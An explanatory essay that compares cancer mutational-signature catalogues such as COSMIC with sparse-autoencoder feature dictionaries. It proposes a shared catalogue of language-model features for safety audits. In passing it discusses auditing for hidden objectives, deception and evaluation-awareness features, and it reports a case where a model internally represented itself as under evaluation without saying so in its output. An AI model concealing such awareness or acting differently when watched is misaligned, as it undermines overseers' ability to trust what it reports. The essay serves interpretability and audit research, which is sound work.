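# A Shared Catalogue of Language-Model Features for Safety Audits: Lessons from Mutational Signatures in Cancer

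## Mutational signatures, model features and what an auditor would want from a catalogue

A mutational signature is a characteristic pattern of mutations that one cause leaves in a cell's genome. Ultraviolet light, tobacco smoke and the failure of a DNA repair system each leave a different pattern. Geneticists infer the patterns from the mutations in large collections of tumours and keep the well-supported ones in public reference sets. The most widely used set is COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026), part of the Catalogue Of Somatic Mutations In Cancer. A laboratory that sequences a new tumour can work out which known patterns account for its mutations and how much they leave unexplained.

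People who study the internals of language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, also break a mixed signal into recurring parts and attach names and evidence to them. But they have no shared reference set. A new model usually gets its own list of internal features, with its own numbering and labels, so auditors who examine models for dangerous behaviour or undisclosed goals start again with each release. Whether auditors could maintain a common list, as geneticists do, depends on how similar the two problems are.

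### From a tumour to a table of counts

Only a small fraction of a cancer's mutations drive its growth. Selection has barely affected the rest, called passengers, so they preserve a record of whatever damaged the cell's DNA or failed to repair it. *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013) turned that observation into the mathematical model that most later methods build on.

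The model needs mutations sorted into types. The simplest mutation replaces one DNA base with another. The four bases (A, C, G and T) allow twelve replacements, but C always pairs with G and A with T across DNA's two strands, so a change from C to T on one strand is a change from G to A on the other. Geneticists describe each change using the strand where the original base was C or T, which leaves six types: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G.

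The bases on either side of a mutation also help identify its cause. Ultraviolet light, for instance, produces C>T changes mainly where two bases that are each C or T sit side by side. Combining the six substitution types with the four possible bases before the mutated one and the four after it gives 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 mutation types, so a tumour can be described by a list of 96 counts. The list doesn't record where in the genome each mutation fell, as *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours* points out. COSMIC classifies other kinds of mutation separately, including 78 types for changes to two adjacent bases and 83 for small insertions and deletions.

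In this model, a signature is a list of 96 probabilities that sum to one, with one probability for each type of mutation. Each is the chance that a mutation caused by a particular process will be of that type. The exposure is the number of mutations the process caused in a particular tumour. A process with the same signature in two patients might have an exposure of 1,000 mutations in one and 20,000 in the other.

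Suppose there were three mutation types instead of 96. Let signature A be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and signature B be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and take a tumour in which A caused 100 mutations and B caused 50.

| Mutation type | Signature A | Signature B | Mutations from A | Mutations from B | Count in the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

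The laboratory sees only the last column, (85, 50, 15). With many tumours, those columns stand side by side in a table C, and the model becomes

C ≈ S × E

where S holds the signatures, one per column, and E holds the exposures, one row per signature and one column per tumour. This is the notation of Maura, Degasperi and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide for mutational signature analysis in hematological malignancies*. The equality is approximate because sequencing errors and minor processes add noise. None of the three tables may contain a negative number, for the plain reason that no process can cause fewer than zero mutations.

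In the toy example the mixture still looks much like A, but the sources of a real mixture can be harder to recognise. Alexandrov and colleagues give a case with six mutation types in which three processes contribute 1,000, 1,500 and 750 mutations and noise adds another 65. The resulting profile of 3,315 mutations has no notable peaks and does not obviously resemble any of the three signatures.

### Extraction, fitting and cosine similarity

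Analysts use the equation in two ways. In extraction, they know only C and have to find both S and E. In fitting, they take S from a reference set and find only E.

One tumour is not enough to extract the signatures. A and B together produce the counts (85, 50, 15), but a single signature of about (0.57, 0.33, 0.10) with an exposure of 150 reproduces them just as well. The problem becomes tractable with a collection of tumours in which the processes mix in different proportions. Alexandrov and colleagues compare it to a party where several people talk at once. Microphones around the room each record every conversation, at a loudness that depends on distance, and with enough recordings one can separate the voices.

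The standard tool is non-negative matrix factorisation, which adjusts S and E step by step to reduce the difference between C and S × E, keeping every entry at zero or above. The user has to supply the number of signatures. *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* applied the method to 21 tumours and found five signatures. In a later test on 100 simulated genomes, built from ten known signatures, Alexandrov and colleagues recovered all ten almost exactly. Because the simulation obeyed the model's assumptions, the test shows that the mathematics works when those assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real tumours.

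Fitting is easier because A and B are already known. In the toy tumour, the first two counts give two equations in two unknowns, with the solution 100 and 50, and the third count checks the answer. With 96 noisy counts there is no exact solution, so the software looks for the non-negative exposures that leave the smallest squared error. Four of the five current tools compared in *Software Choice Matters in Mutational Signature Refitting* do this.

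Extraction and fitting partly cover each other's weaknesses. Extraction can discover new signatures, but it may merge two processes that tend to occur together, or split one process in two. Fitting measures exposures better and can run on a single tumour, but it cannot find signatures missing from the reference list. Maura and colleagues ran both on 30 cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Extraction produced a new signature, which they named MM1. Fitting missed it because it was not among the 30 signatures then in COSMIC. According to Sartori, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Mutational signatures in hematological malignancies*, Maura's group recommends extracting signatures from the new cohort, matching them to the reference set, and then fitting each tumour using only the signatures found.

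The matching step needs a measure of resemblance, and the usual one is cosine similarity. For two profiles u and v, one multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For profiles without negative entries, the similarity lies between 0 (no types in common) and 1 (identical proportions). The total number of mutations doesn't affect it, so a tumour with 200 mutations from A and 100 from B, which has the counts (170, 100, 30), has a similarity of exactly 1 to the first tumour. Signatures A and B have a similarity of only about 0.26, but the mixed tumour scores 0.92 against A even though a third of its mutations came from B. A high score between raw counts and a reference entry is therefore poor evidence that a single process produced all the mutations, which is one reason analysts separate the processes before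 comparing anything with the reference set.

### Features inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's activation vector. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

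*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about these vectors. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

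If both hold, the way to read an activation vector is to find the directions and measure how much of each is present. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do so. It approximates an activation vector x as

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on that token. The units are called latents, and the full set is the dictionary. To compute each fᵢ(x), the SAE takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training reduces both the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty on the size of the activations. The penalty makes the description sparse, meaning that nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero for any one token. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token, a design known as TopK.

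Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

In terms of C ≈ S × E, a direction corresponds to a signature and a latent's activation to an exposure. Both methods explain many mixed observations as combinations of a shared set of parts. Only a few parts are present in any one observation, and none can be present in a negative amount.

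Unlike a signature, a latent's direction can have negative entries. COSMIC lists well over a hundred signatures, while a single dictionary can hold millions of latents. The most important difference is that the 96 rows of the genomic table mean the same thing for every tumour, because chemistry fixes them, whereas the rows of an activation vector are specific to one model. Two models may have vectors of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, there is no reason for the seventeenth entry in one to correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Researchers can therefore use cosine similarity to compare signatures from any two laboratories, but to compare the directions of latents from different models, they first need a way to translate between the models' activations.

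A latent is also not the same thing as a feature. The latent is a unit of the dictionary, and the feature is what the model represents, and the match between them can fail on either side. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, so the model had features for which the dictionary had no unit. In the other direction, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge activated strongly on references to the bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. (Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the units themselves "features".)

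After training, latents have numbers but no names. The usual way to name one is to collect the passages on which it activates most strongly and have a language model write a short description. A second step tests the description, for example by checking whether a reader given only the description can predict where the latent will activate in new text. Descriptions tend to pass such tests for strong activations. It is harder to check the converse, that the latent activates whenever its supposed subject comes up, because the tester has to gather unbiased examples of the subject. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat every automatic label as a hypothesis, which seems right.

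These labels rest on correlation. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. They suppress a latent by subtracting its contribution, fᵢ(x) dᵢ, from the activation vector, or they add some multiple of dᵢ. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent activated on errors in computer code but not on typing mistakes in English prose. Forcing it up on correct code made the model produce a false error message, and forcing it down on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have given without the fault. Geneticists cannot add a signature to a patient's tumour to see what happens, so researchers studying models can test causation more directly.

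In late 2026, researchers disputed whether anyone needs learned dictionaries. The field had adopted them because individual neurons, the units already built into a model, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the evidence, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In reply, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the families compared, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in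 the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting little superposition in the neurons but a good deal in the residual stream, where the SAE of Templeton and colleagues operates.

A catalogue could be built on either dictionary features or neurons. Using neurons spares the auditor from training a dictionary, but neurons, like dictionary features, do not come with names that carry over from one model to another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds the name "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. There is little reason to expect neuron 2760 in layer 28 of an unrelated model to have anything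 to do with Johns.

### What stable identifiers would give an auditor

The Golden Gate Bridge latent's identifier, 34M/31164353, gives its position in the 34-million-latent dictionary of one version of one model. By contrast, a hospital in Brazil and a laboratory in Cambridge can both report SBS4, COSMIC's identifier for the tobacco signature, and mean the same profile. The COSMIC entry gives that profile, the proposed cause, the tissues in which the signature occurs, its associations with other signatures, and how it has changed as the analysis has improved.

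*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal practice, in which researchers train a dictionary and label its latents separately for each model. The proposal is to give features identifiers like those in COSMIC. Several recent papers have tried to build the methods this would need. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), for example, latent 19604 of a single dictionary responds to cardinal numbers in every model displayed, including one that wasn't used to train the dictionary. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design with one shared dictionary for common concepts and a private dictionary for concepts specific to each model.

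If the machinery works, the most direct gain for an auditor is being able to compare models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how its researchers use SAEs to study worrying behaviour. They find transcripts in which a model did something concerning, look for the important latents active in them, and then use those latents for purposes such as monitoring other transcripts. Some of these latents track general tendencies, such as distress or the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. An auditor would like to know whether evaluation awareness is more active in this year's model than in last year's, or in one company's model than in another's, on the same tests. If the models have separate dictionaries, somebody must first establish that latent 4,012 in one and latent 88,730 in the other are the same thing. A shared identifier would let the auditor go straight to comparing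 the feature's exposure in each model, as researchers do for a mutational signature in two tumours.

Auditors should ask about exposure in any case. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and power-seeking but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying. A competent model of human language will represent deception, so an auditor needs to know when the feature is active and how it affects the model's behaviour.

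A shared catalogue would also let auditors reuse earlier work. Labelling millions of latents is expensive even when machines write the labels, and careful testing with interventions costs more per latent. Cancer genomics already allows this kind of reuse. Sartori and colleagues report that in breast cancer, signatures of homologous recombination deficiency, a failure of DNA repair, are associated with sensitivity to platinum chemotherapy and to drugs called PARP inhibitors. A clinician who finds such a signature in a new patient can use this established link without repeating the research.

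The saving would be smaller for models, because some of the evidence transfers to a new model better than the rest. A description of what activates an entry could plausibly hold for the next model. Proof that the entry drives a behaviour in one model is weaker evidence about another, which might represent the same feature without using it. Wu and Che's method allows for this by not counting an entry's activation on a prompt as evidence about the new model until something else supports it, such as a match with the behaviour under investigation or a response to intervention.

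The third gain, and perhaps the one auditors need most, is a definition of "unusual". Wu and Che open with a model that refuses requests unevenly across social groups, or that inserts a planted talking point into its answers. The auditor has to decide whether the cause is common to most models, shared within a family, or specific to this one, because each needs a different fix. A dictionary trained only on the suspect model gives the auditor nothing to compare it with. With a reference set, whatever the entries fail to reconstruct is, by definition, unusual relative to the models used to build the set. Wu and Che call their version a reference feature atlas.

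Geneticists already use the word in this relative sense. *Multispecimen Genomic Profiling Reveals Inter-Specimen Heterogeneity*, a study of a rare abdominal cancer, classed an extracted profile as unmatched when its cosine similarity to every COSMIC entry was below 0.80. The researchers gave the one unmatched profile a provisional name but stated that this did not establish a new mutational process, because they had only 235 mutations from 57 samples. An auditor who finds something outside the reference set would be in the same position. It could be a hidden objective, an ordinary feature that the reference models lacked, or noise.

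The effort of building a catalogue could go to other work instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a strong reason to look inside models: the newest ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. But he also reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models into components to work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. One of the newer tools needs no dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented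 itself as under evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

Free text is easier to read than a list of latents, and it may well be better for investigating a single incident. But it is hard to count, because someone has to judge each time whether two descriptions, written about different models, refer to the same internal feature. A catalogue lets auditors make that judgement once and record their reasons.

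Maintainers of such a catalogue would have to do several jobs that geneticists already do, with varying success. They would need to show that separately trained models contain the same features, because a shared catalogue depends on shared features. They would need a common set of coordinates for describing models, like the 96 mutation types used for tumours. They would have to decide how finely to divide the entries, which affects how many there are, and what evidence is needed to add one. Auditors using the catalogue would have to assign activity to the correct entry when two are alike, and handle new models that contain something no entry describes. The maintainers would also have to correct and extend the catalogue over the years without making earlier audits unreadable.

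## Whether separately trained models contain the same features

A reference set is useful only if its entries turn up again in new cases. Mutational signatures do, because the same cause leaves much the same profile in unrelated people. Ultraviolet light, for example, damages DNA by the same chemistry in every patient, and every patient's DNA uses the same four bases. *Computational tools to detect signatures of mutational processes in DNA from tumours* cites an experiment in which Kucab and colleagues exposed cultured human stem cells to 79 known or suspected carcinogens. About half of these agents left a specific signature, and some of the signatures resembled ones already found in tumours.

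Two extractions never give exactly the same profile, so researchers have to decide how similar two profiles must be to count as the same signature. An extracted signature counts as new if its cosine similarity to every reference entry falls below a cut-off, which some studies set at 0.75 and others at 0.80. In the review's example, 563 lung cancers yielded seven signatures, labelled a to g. Signature f matches COSMIC's signature 5 at a cut-off of 0.75 but counts as new at 0.80. Signature g presents a different problem because it resembles both signatures 12 and 26.

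The reviewers also tested six cut-offs on simulated tumours, where they knew the true signatures. Stricter cut-offs did slightly worse, because a real signature extracted with some noise could fall below the cut-off and be counted as a false discovery. The choice of cut-off had a fairly small effect overall, so it can change the outcome for one disputed entry without changing the reference set much.

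### Geometry, latents and causal role

Language models share causes in a loose sense, because their developers train them on overlapping text and mostly to predict the next token. But when researchers report that two models have "learned the same thing", they may be making any of three claims.

Two separately trained models can share features in three senses. Their overall geometry can match, so that both models represent the same inputs as similar. For example, if the vectors for two recipes are close together and far from the vector for a tax form in one model, the same is true in the other. Individual latents can match, so that a latent in one model's dictionary has a counterpart in the other's that responds to the same inputs. Matched features can also have the same causal role, so that suppressing either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way.

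One of these claims can be true when another is false. Rotating all of a model's activation vectors together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so comparing distances cannot identify which directions are the features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes the difference to each method's assumptions. Methods for comparing geometry typically treat two representations as equivalent if a shift, a rotation or a rescaling turns one into the other. Dictionary methods also assume that the underlying representation is sparse. Matching latents may also differ in causal role, since a model can represent a feature without using it.

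A catalogue requires individual latents to recur across models, because each entry describes one feature. Similar geometry would make it easier to translate between models and look for a feature, but it would not establish that the feature recurs. An auditor who wants to predict what a new model will do from an active entry also needs evidence that the feature has the same causal role in that model.

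### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the best-known case for shared geometry. They propose that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective and one learns from images while another learns from text. They describe each model by its kernel, a table of the similarity between its vectors for every pair of inputs:

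K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

Here f(x) is the model's vector for input x, and the brackets stand for the inner product. The comparison of two kernels gives each input a score, which is the share of its k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. With k = 10 and three neighbours in common, the score is 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. One reason they suggest is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Another is that larger models are more likely to be able to find the best representation,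 if there is one.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of this evidence came from how similarity was measured. Measures that compare two geometries as a whole give positive scores even to unrelated random vectors, and the error grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best pair, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which input in one model was paired with which in the other, and recording how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard whole-geometry measure, but stayed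 near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be only vaguely related to it, and two models can agree on them because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap at k = 10 between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a dense collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption naming the same make of car, so the two don't match even though both choices are reasonable. The trend for stronger language models to agree more with vision models also didn't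 continue in recent language models, at least when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data depict one world and the pairs of examples used in training relate the same states of that world. The paper argues that language models match vision models only partly because next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach such agreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) supports the critics on the original dataset, and concludes that agreement with vision models may track semantic knowledge more closely than general capability.

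Most of this dispute is about comparing image models with text models, so it matters little for a catalogue of language-model features. Koepke and colleagues' control experiments are encouraging. When they enlarged the collection in the same way for two models of the same kind, such as two language models, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The ordering of similarities within a category was also almost identical across six language models from different families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. That last test used descriptions of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the models may not agree as closely on subjects such as deceiving a user or being under evaluation.

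### One model, two dictionaries

SAEs can learn different latents even from activations with identical geometry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. The activations were the same in every run, so any differences between the latents had to come from the SAEs.

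Since latents come in an arbitrary order, Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. Each latent has an encoder vector (the weights that detect it) and a decoder vector (its direction dᵢ). The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of two sets that gives the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

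By this test, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Comparing an SAE with more seeds slowly raised the share of its latents that had a match. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

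The cut-off of 0.7 isn't really comparable to the higher ones geneticists use. Signatures have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones usually overlap to some extent, whereas two random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M rarely have a similarity above 0.1. The cut-off is not entirely arbitrary, because the similarities of the paired latents fell into a high group and a low group, with fewer pairs in between.

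The percentages depend heavily on how the dictionary is built. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older penalty on activation size overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies using smaller dictionaries of the older type had found more than 90% of latents shared. Overlap fell when the dictionary had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Maintainers could use this sensitivity when deciding how large a dictionary to trust. The 30% figure therefore describes a large TopK dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, not the share of the model's features that are real.

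Some of the unmatched latents are meaningful, although latents found by more SAEs had better descriptions on average. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it would activate with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE activated on fragments of words, often in foreign languages, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. The latents that activated least often were the most likely to lack a counterpart. This is a problem for auditors, because a hidden objective could well be inactive on most ordinary text, and a dictionary might include or miss it depending on the seed.

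Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as the definitive list of a model's features. Geneticists have a milder form of the same problem, because the factorisation that produces mutational signatures has no unique solution either. A latent found in only one training run should therefore not become a catalogue entry, however good its description.

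### Matching latents between different models

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the dictionaries of two models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and can draw directly on earlier tokens when processing each new one. Mamba-130M instead carries forward a running state that it updates with each token. Both models were trained on the same collection of text and split it into the same tokens.

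Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model, then ran a million tokens through both. For each Pythia latent, they searched every layer of Mamba for the latent whose activations correlated with it most strongly. To see how much of any mismatch came from the architecture, they repeated the search between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

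| What differed | Average correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| Only the seed of the SAEs | 0.806 |
| The seed of the model | 0.725 |
| The architecture of the model | 0.681 |
| Baseline: a random SAE | below 0.2 |

Retraining the dictionary on an unchanged model lowers the average from a perfect 1 to about 0.81. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by 0.04 more. These drops can't strictly be added together, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference between models comes from the dictionaries used to examine them. Training one dictionary on several models together is one way to avoid this problem.

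Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between SAE seeds, while Paulo and Belrose report a 42% match rate for the same Pythia model, partly because the two teams measured different things. Paulo and Belrose compared the directions of the latents, while Wang and colleagues checked whether latents activated on the same tokens and reported an average, with no threshold for a match. Wang and colleagues also used the older type of SAE, which is more stable, in their main experiments. The one-to-one rule explains little of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share of matches without it. As with signature f, whether two latents count as the same depends partly on the criterion used.

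How closely features match also depends on their complexity. More than a quarter of the Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, and these were typically very simple, activating on a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. More complex latents mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 were usually uninterpretable. Two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly, so Wang and colleagues don't treat a middling score as evidence that a feature is missing from the other model. For the same reason, they could not identify any feature that clearly belonged to only one of the architectures.

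That is a reasonable reading, but it leaves a problem for auditors because the entries they care about most, such as deception and evaluation awareness, are abstract. A catalogue of features for commas and suffixes would carry over to new models very well but be of little use in an audit. For abstract entries, a correlation of 0.5 could mean the same feature activating most strongly on different examples, or two related features, and an auditor can't tell which from the correlation alone.

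Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, also paired latents by how strongly their activations correlated, then tested whether the paired latents were arranged in the same way in both models. One of their measures, SVCCA, finds the combinations of directions in the two sets that correlate best and averages those correlations. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B, the paired latents scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents within each model, gave a much weaker score of 0.195, but this was still far above chance.

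Those scores apply only to pairs that passed a strict filter. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models. Among the remaining pairs, groups of latents about one subject were often arranged similarly in both models. Latents for emotions scored 0.83 between two Pythia models, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, but the result for country latents was not statistically significant between two generations of Gemma. Lan and colleagues also found sets of pairs with a fairly high average activation correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03, so latents can match individually without being arranged similarly.

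The selection requires a shared keyword, so the result is probably better for concrete words than it would be for abstract features. The method also works only if both models split text into the same tokens, which rules out many of the comparisons an auditor would want to make between different companies' models.

Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular use. This should be the easiest case for an auditor, who can try the original model's dictionary unchanged on the new version. The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested this on two models. Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had activations very close to the original's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and the old SAE still worked reasonably well. For Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the old SAE reconstructed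 the activations much less accurately, though some individual features may have survived.

The Gemma model had extra training to follow instructions, so the two cases are not a clean comparison, and two models are too few to establish a general rule. They do show that a dictionary made for one model may not fit another in the same family. Measuring how similar the models' activations are takes little compute, so an auditor could do it before relying on an older catalogue entry.

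### Whether matched features do the same job

Correlations between activations don't establish what a feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A latent that activates on both safety tests and job interviews might represent being evaluated, or it might represent "safety test or job interview". Both readings predict the same activations on any text that contains only those cases. Finding a latent in another model that activates on the same text doesn't settle which reading is right, because that latent could also represent either one. The paper recommends studying what a representation contributes to a task.

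Wang and colleagues did this for induction, a well-understood behaviour in which language models that have seen the sequence A B tend to predict B when A appears again. In a Transformer, one component records the previous token at each token, and another uses that record to find what followed A the last time. They traced the process in Mamba by replacing selected activations with those from an altered text and observing how the prediction changed. Mamba also combines A and B into a stored record and retrieves it when A returns, but it writes the record one token later than a Transformer does.

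So the two architectures run the same algorithm with different parts and different timing. This supports the claim about causal role for a simple mechanism. But an auditor who compares activations token by token could miss a real match because one model is a step behind the other.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, studied interference, in which two latents in a dictionary have unrelated meanings but similar directions, so that pushing the model along one also moves its predictions towards the subject of the other. They found many interfering pairs common to two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, although one might expect interference to be an accident of training that differs in every model. They asked two language models to look for a hidden connection in 459,229 of these pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in only 27.7% of cases.

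Interventions based on the shared pairs also shifted the predictions of much larger Llama and Gemma models in the expected direction. The effect appeared for some types of feature, such as locations, but was unclear for several others. Unlike activation correlations, these interventions provide evidence about behaviour. But Gong and colleagues didn't locate the corresponding features inside the larger models, so the result shows that some structure carries over, but not which entries do.

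Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two models have similar internals. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies in which models agreed in function even though their internal representations did not align. A direct test would be to suppress each latent of a matched pair in its own model and compare how the outputs change. Until someone runs that test for an entry, a catalogue could record that the feature recurs, but it should list the effects on behaviour separately for each model.

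## Describing different models in one set of coordinates

Language models have no ready-made counterpart to the 96 mutation types. The four models behind SharedSAE (Ognev and colleagues, September 2026) are all small, with one to two billion parameters, but they differ in almost every respect that matters here. Three have activation vectors of 2,048 numbers, and Gemma-3-1B has vectors of 1,152. The models have between 16 and 28 layers. Each has its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two in another. The typical magnitude of an activation vector also varies about a thousandfold across the models.

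Someone therefore has to construct the coordinates, and the coordinates they choose determine which differences a catalogue can record. Geneticists had to make a similar choice for a class of mutation that the 96 types don't cover.

### The dispute over insertions and deletions

The 96 types follow almost directly from DNA having four bases. Small insertions and deletions, or indels, add or remove a short stretch of DNA, and COSMIC states that they have no single natural set of types. COSMIC's *ID24* (2026), the page for one indel signature, explains how the designers of the indel types arrived at 83. They knew that indels are usually one to ten bases long, that they occur more often where the sequence repeats, and that some deletions have short matching sequences at their edges. They wanted to capture all of this without using too many types, because most genomes contain far fewer indels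 than substitutions. They also acknowledged that other researchers might prefer a different scheme.

Koh, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A redefined InDel taxonomy provides insights into mutational signatures*, proposed an indel classification with 89 types. They object to how the 83-type scheme handles long runs of a single base, such as TTTTTTTT. The enzymes that copy DNA tend to slip on these runs, and mismatch repair corrects most of the slips. When mismatch repair fails, indels build up, especially in the longest runs. But the 83-type scheme puts every loss of a T from a run of six or more into one type, and every gain of a T in a run of five or more into another, so it doesn't distinguish between long runs of different lengths.

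To test whether this mattered, Koh and colleagues edited human cells to disable certain repair genes or the proofreading function of the copying enzymes. They grew the cells for about seven weeks and sequenced their DNA. Disabling the repair gene MSH2 or MLH1 multiplied the number of indels by about 55. But when indels were sorted into the 83 types, the profiles of the edited cells had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to those of unedited cells, because most of the new indels fell into those two types. When Koh and colleagues fitted the repair-failure profiles with COSMIC's signatures, the fit assigned them to ID1 and ID2, which COSMIC attributes to ordinary copying errors, rather than to ID7, which it attributes to failed mismatch repair.

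The new scheme started with 476 types of indel, which recorded the neighbouring bases and the length of the run. Koh and colleagues then counted indels of each type in 18,522 tumours, removed the types that never occurred and merged those that rarely did, which left 89. The average similarity between edited and unedited cells fell to 0.68. The experimental samples yielded four signatures instead of two. Using the 89 types, Koh and colleagues found 37 signatures in 4,775 tumours from seven kinds of cancer, and 27 of these were new.

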